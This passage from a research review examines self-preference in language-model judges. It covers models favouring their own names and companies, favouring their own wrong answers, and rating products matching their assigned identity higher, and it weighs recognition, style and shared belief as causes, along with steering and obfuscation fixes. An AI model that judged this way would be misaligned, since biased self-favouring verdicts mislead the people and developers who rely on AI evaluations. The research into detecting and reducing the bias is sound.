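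The split by recognition is clearest on LiveCodeBench, where judges were lenient only towards code they claimed as their own. The recognition explanation predicts this, but the researchers didn't change what the judges recognised. A judge that claims code because it looks correct will also tend to pass it. Some models also claim far more texts than others do, so the split may partly reflect differences between lenient and strict judges.

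### Preference for a name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested the effect of names without asking models to judge their own writing. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of words the model assigned in its own favour, so 0.5 is chance.

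On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured their own names, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's API instead. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions included the model's name, so they added a line to the system prompt that identified the model either correctly or as its rival.

| Model and rival | No name given | Told its true name | Told it is the rival |
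| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | Not reported | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | Not reported | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The preference followed the assigned identity, reversing in three of the four comparisons and nearly vanishing in the other. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented model, favoured that name too. The effect extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o paired OpenAI with good words and Google with bad ones when told it was ChatGPT, and did the opposite when told it was Gemini. The effect was weaker for the companies' chief executives.

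The name also affected practical judgments. In one test, a model rated a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. In others, it rated security software or a medical chatbot built on a particular model. In 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher, usually by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

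Lehr and colleagues argue that mentioning the name wasn't enough to cause the effect, because "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. They also argue against role-play as the explanation, because telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias. But a model told to be neutral can still write as ChatGPT. Speaker-level consistency predicts that a character called ChatGPT will speak well of ChatGPT, whichever model writes the lines. It can also explain why models with no assigned name paired "me" with good words, since people usually describe themselves favourably.

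Names can't explain self-preference in tests where the answers are unlabelled. Through the API, GPT-4o favoured its own name only when told which model it was. Without labels, a judge would have to recognise its own writing and connect it with a name before the name could affect its choice.

### What happens when researchers intervene

Hiding authorship removes the influence of labels, but most of the preference remains. In the summary experiment, removing correct labels lowered the two GPT models' scores by only 0.02 to 0.03.

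Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide the author's style as well. Their judges compared answers, each with a short explanation, to multiple-choice questions about long passages. The study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Here too, judges tended to prefer the answers they claimed as their own (r = 0.63).

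Replacing two words in a judge's own explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and more likely to choose the correct answer. Kimi K2's accuracy, for example, rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited explanations. Edits to a judge's own answers also affected it more than edits to other models' answers.

This supports a role for style, but it doesn't separate recognition from familiarity, because an unexpected synonym is likely to make the text both less predictable to the model that wrote it and harder for that model to recognise. The changes in verdicts and recognition also differed in size across judges. Among four additional judges, Mistral Small's correct choices rose most, from 26.8% to 33.5%, but its recognition accuracy fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%. In a similar test with restyled code, Llama-3.3-70B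 chose GPT-3.5's correct solution 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%, while its recognition accuracy stayed at about 14%. The code samples were small, but in both cases something other than explicit recognition seems to have changed the verdict.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more, whereas self-preference should have fallen if style were its main cause. With the difference in style gone, the answers differed only in content, and the judges chose the one they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief.

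A judge can also share the belief behind an answer it didn't write. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to three models on the same set of questions. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own losing answers 30.0% of the time, which was 6.5 percentage points less often than it voted for other models' losing answers. Llama-3.1-8B also favoured other models' losing answers, by 7.6 points. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own, by 6.5 points.

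Style still mattered in another test, which paired the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with one written by the rival. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option when their own explanation supported it, while the two smaller models became less likely to. Larger models may also write more convincing explanations, so their shift could partly reflect a preference for better arguments.

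In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the preference by changing the model's activations. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare its XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which preferences were justified. They then calculated the difference between the judge's activations in biased and unbiased choices, and added a direction based on it to the activations while the model judged new pairs.

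With authorship hidden, this reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, but also 87% of the justified ones and 23% of its correct choices of the other summary. A direction found by a second method also reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, along with about half of each kind of correct choice. Fine-tuning reversed only 49% of the unjustified choices, but it also reversed only 11% of the justified choices of the judge's own summary and 8% of the correct choices of the other.

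The first direction seems to make the judge less likely to choose its own summary, whether or not that summary is better. It could therefore be reducing a general preference for Llama's style. Barzdukas and colleagues could check this by steering the model while it judges pairs of summaries written by other models, including some in a style similar to Llama's.

They also derived the direction from the judge's preferences, so it can't show whether recognition caused those preferences. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction that makes a model claim or deny that it wrote a text, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers could add this direction while the model reads one of two equally good summaries by other models, then ask only which summary is better. If the model preferred the summary it had been steered to claim, that would show that recognition can cause a preference without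 any difference in style or predictability.
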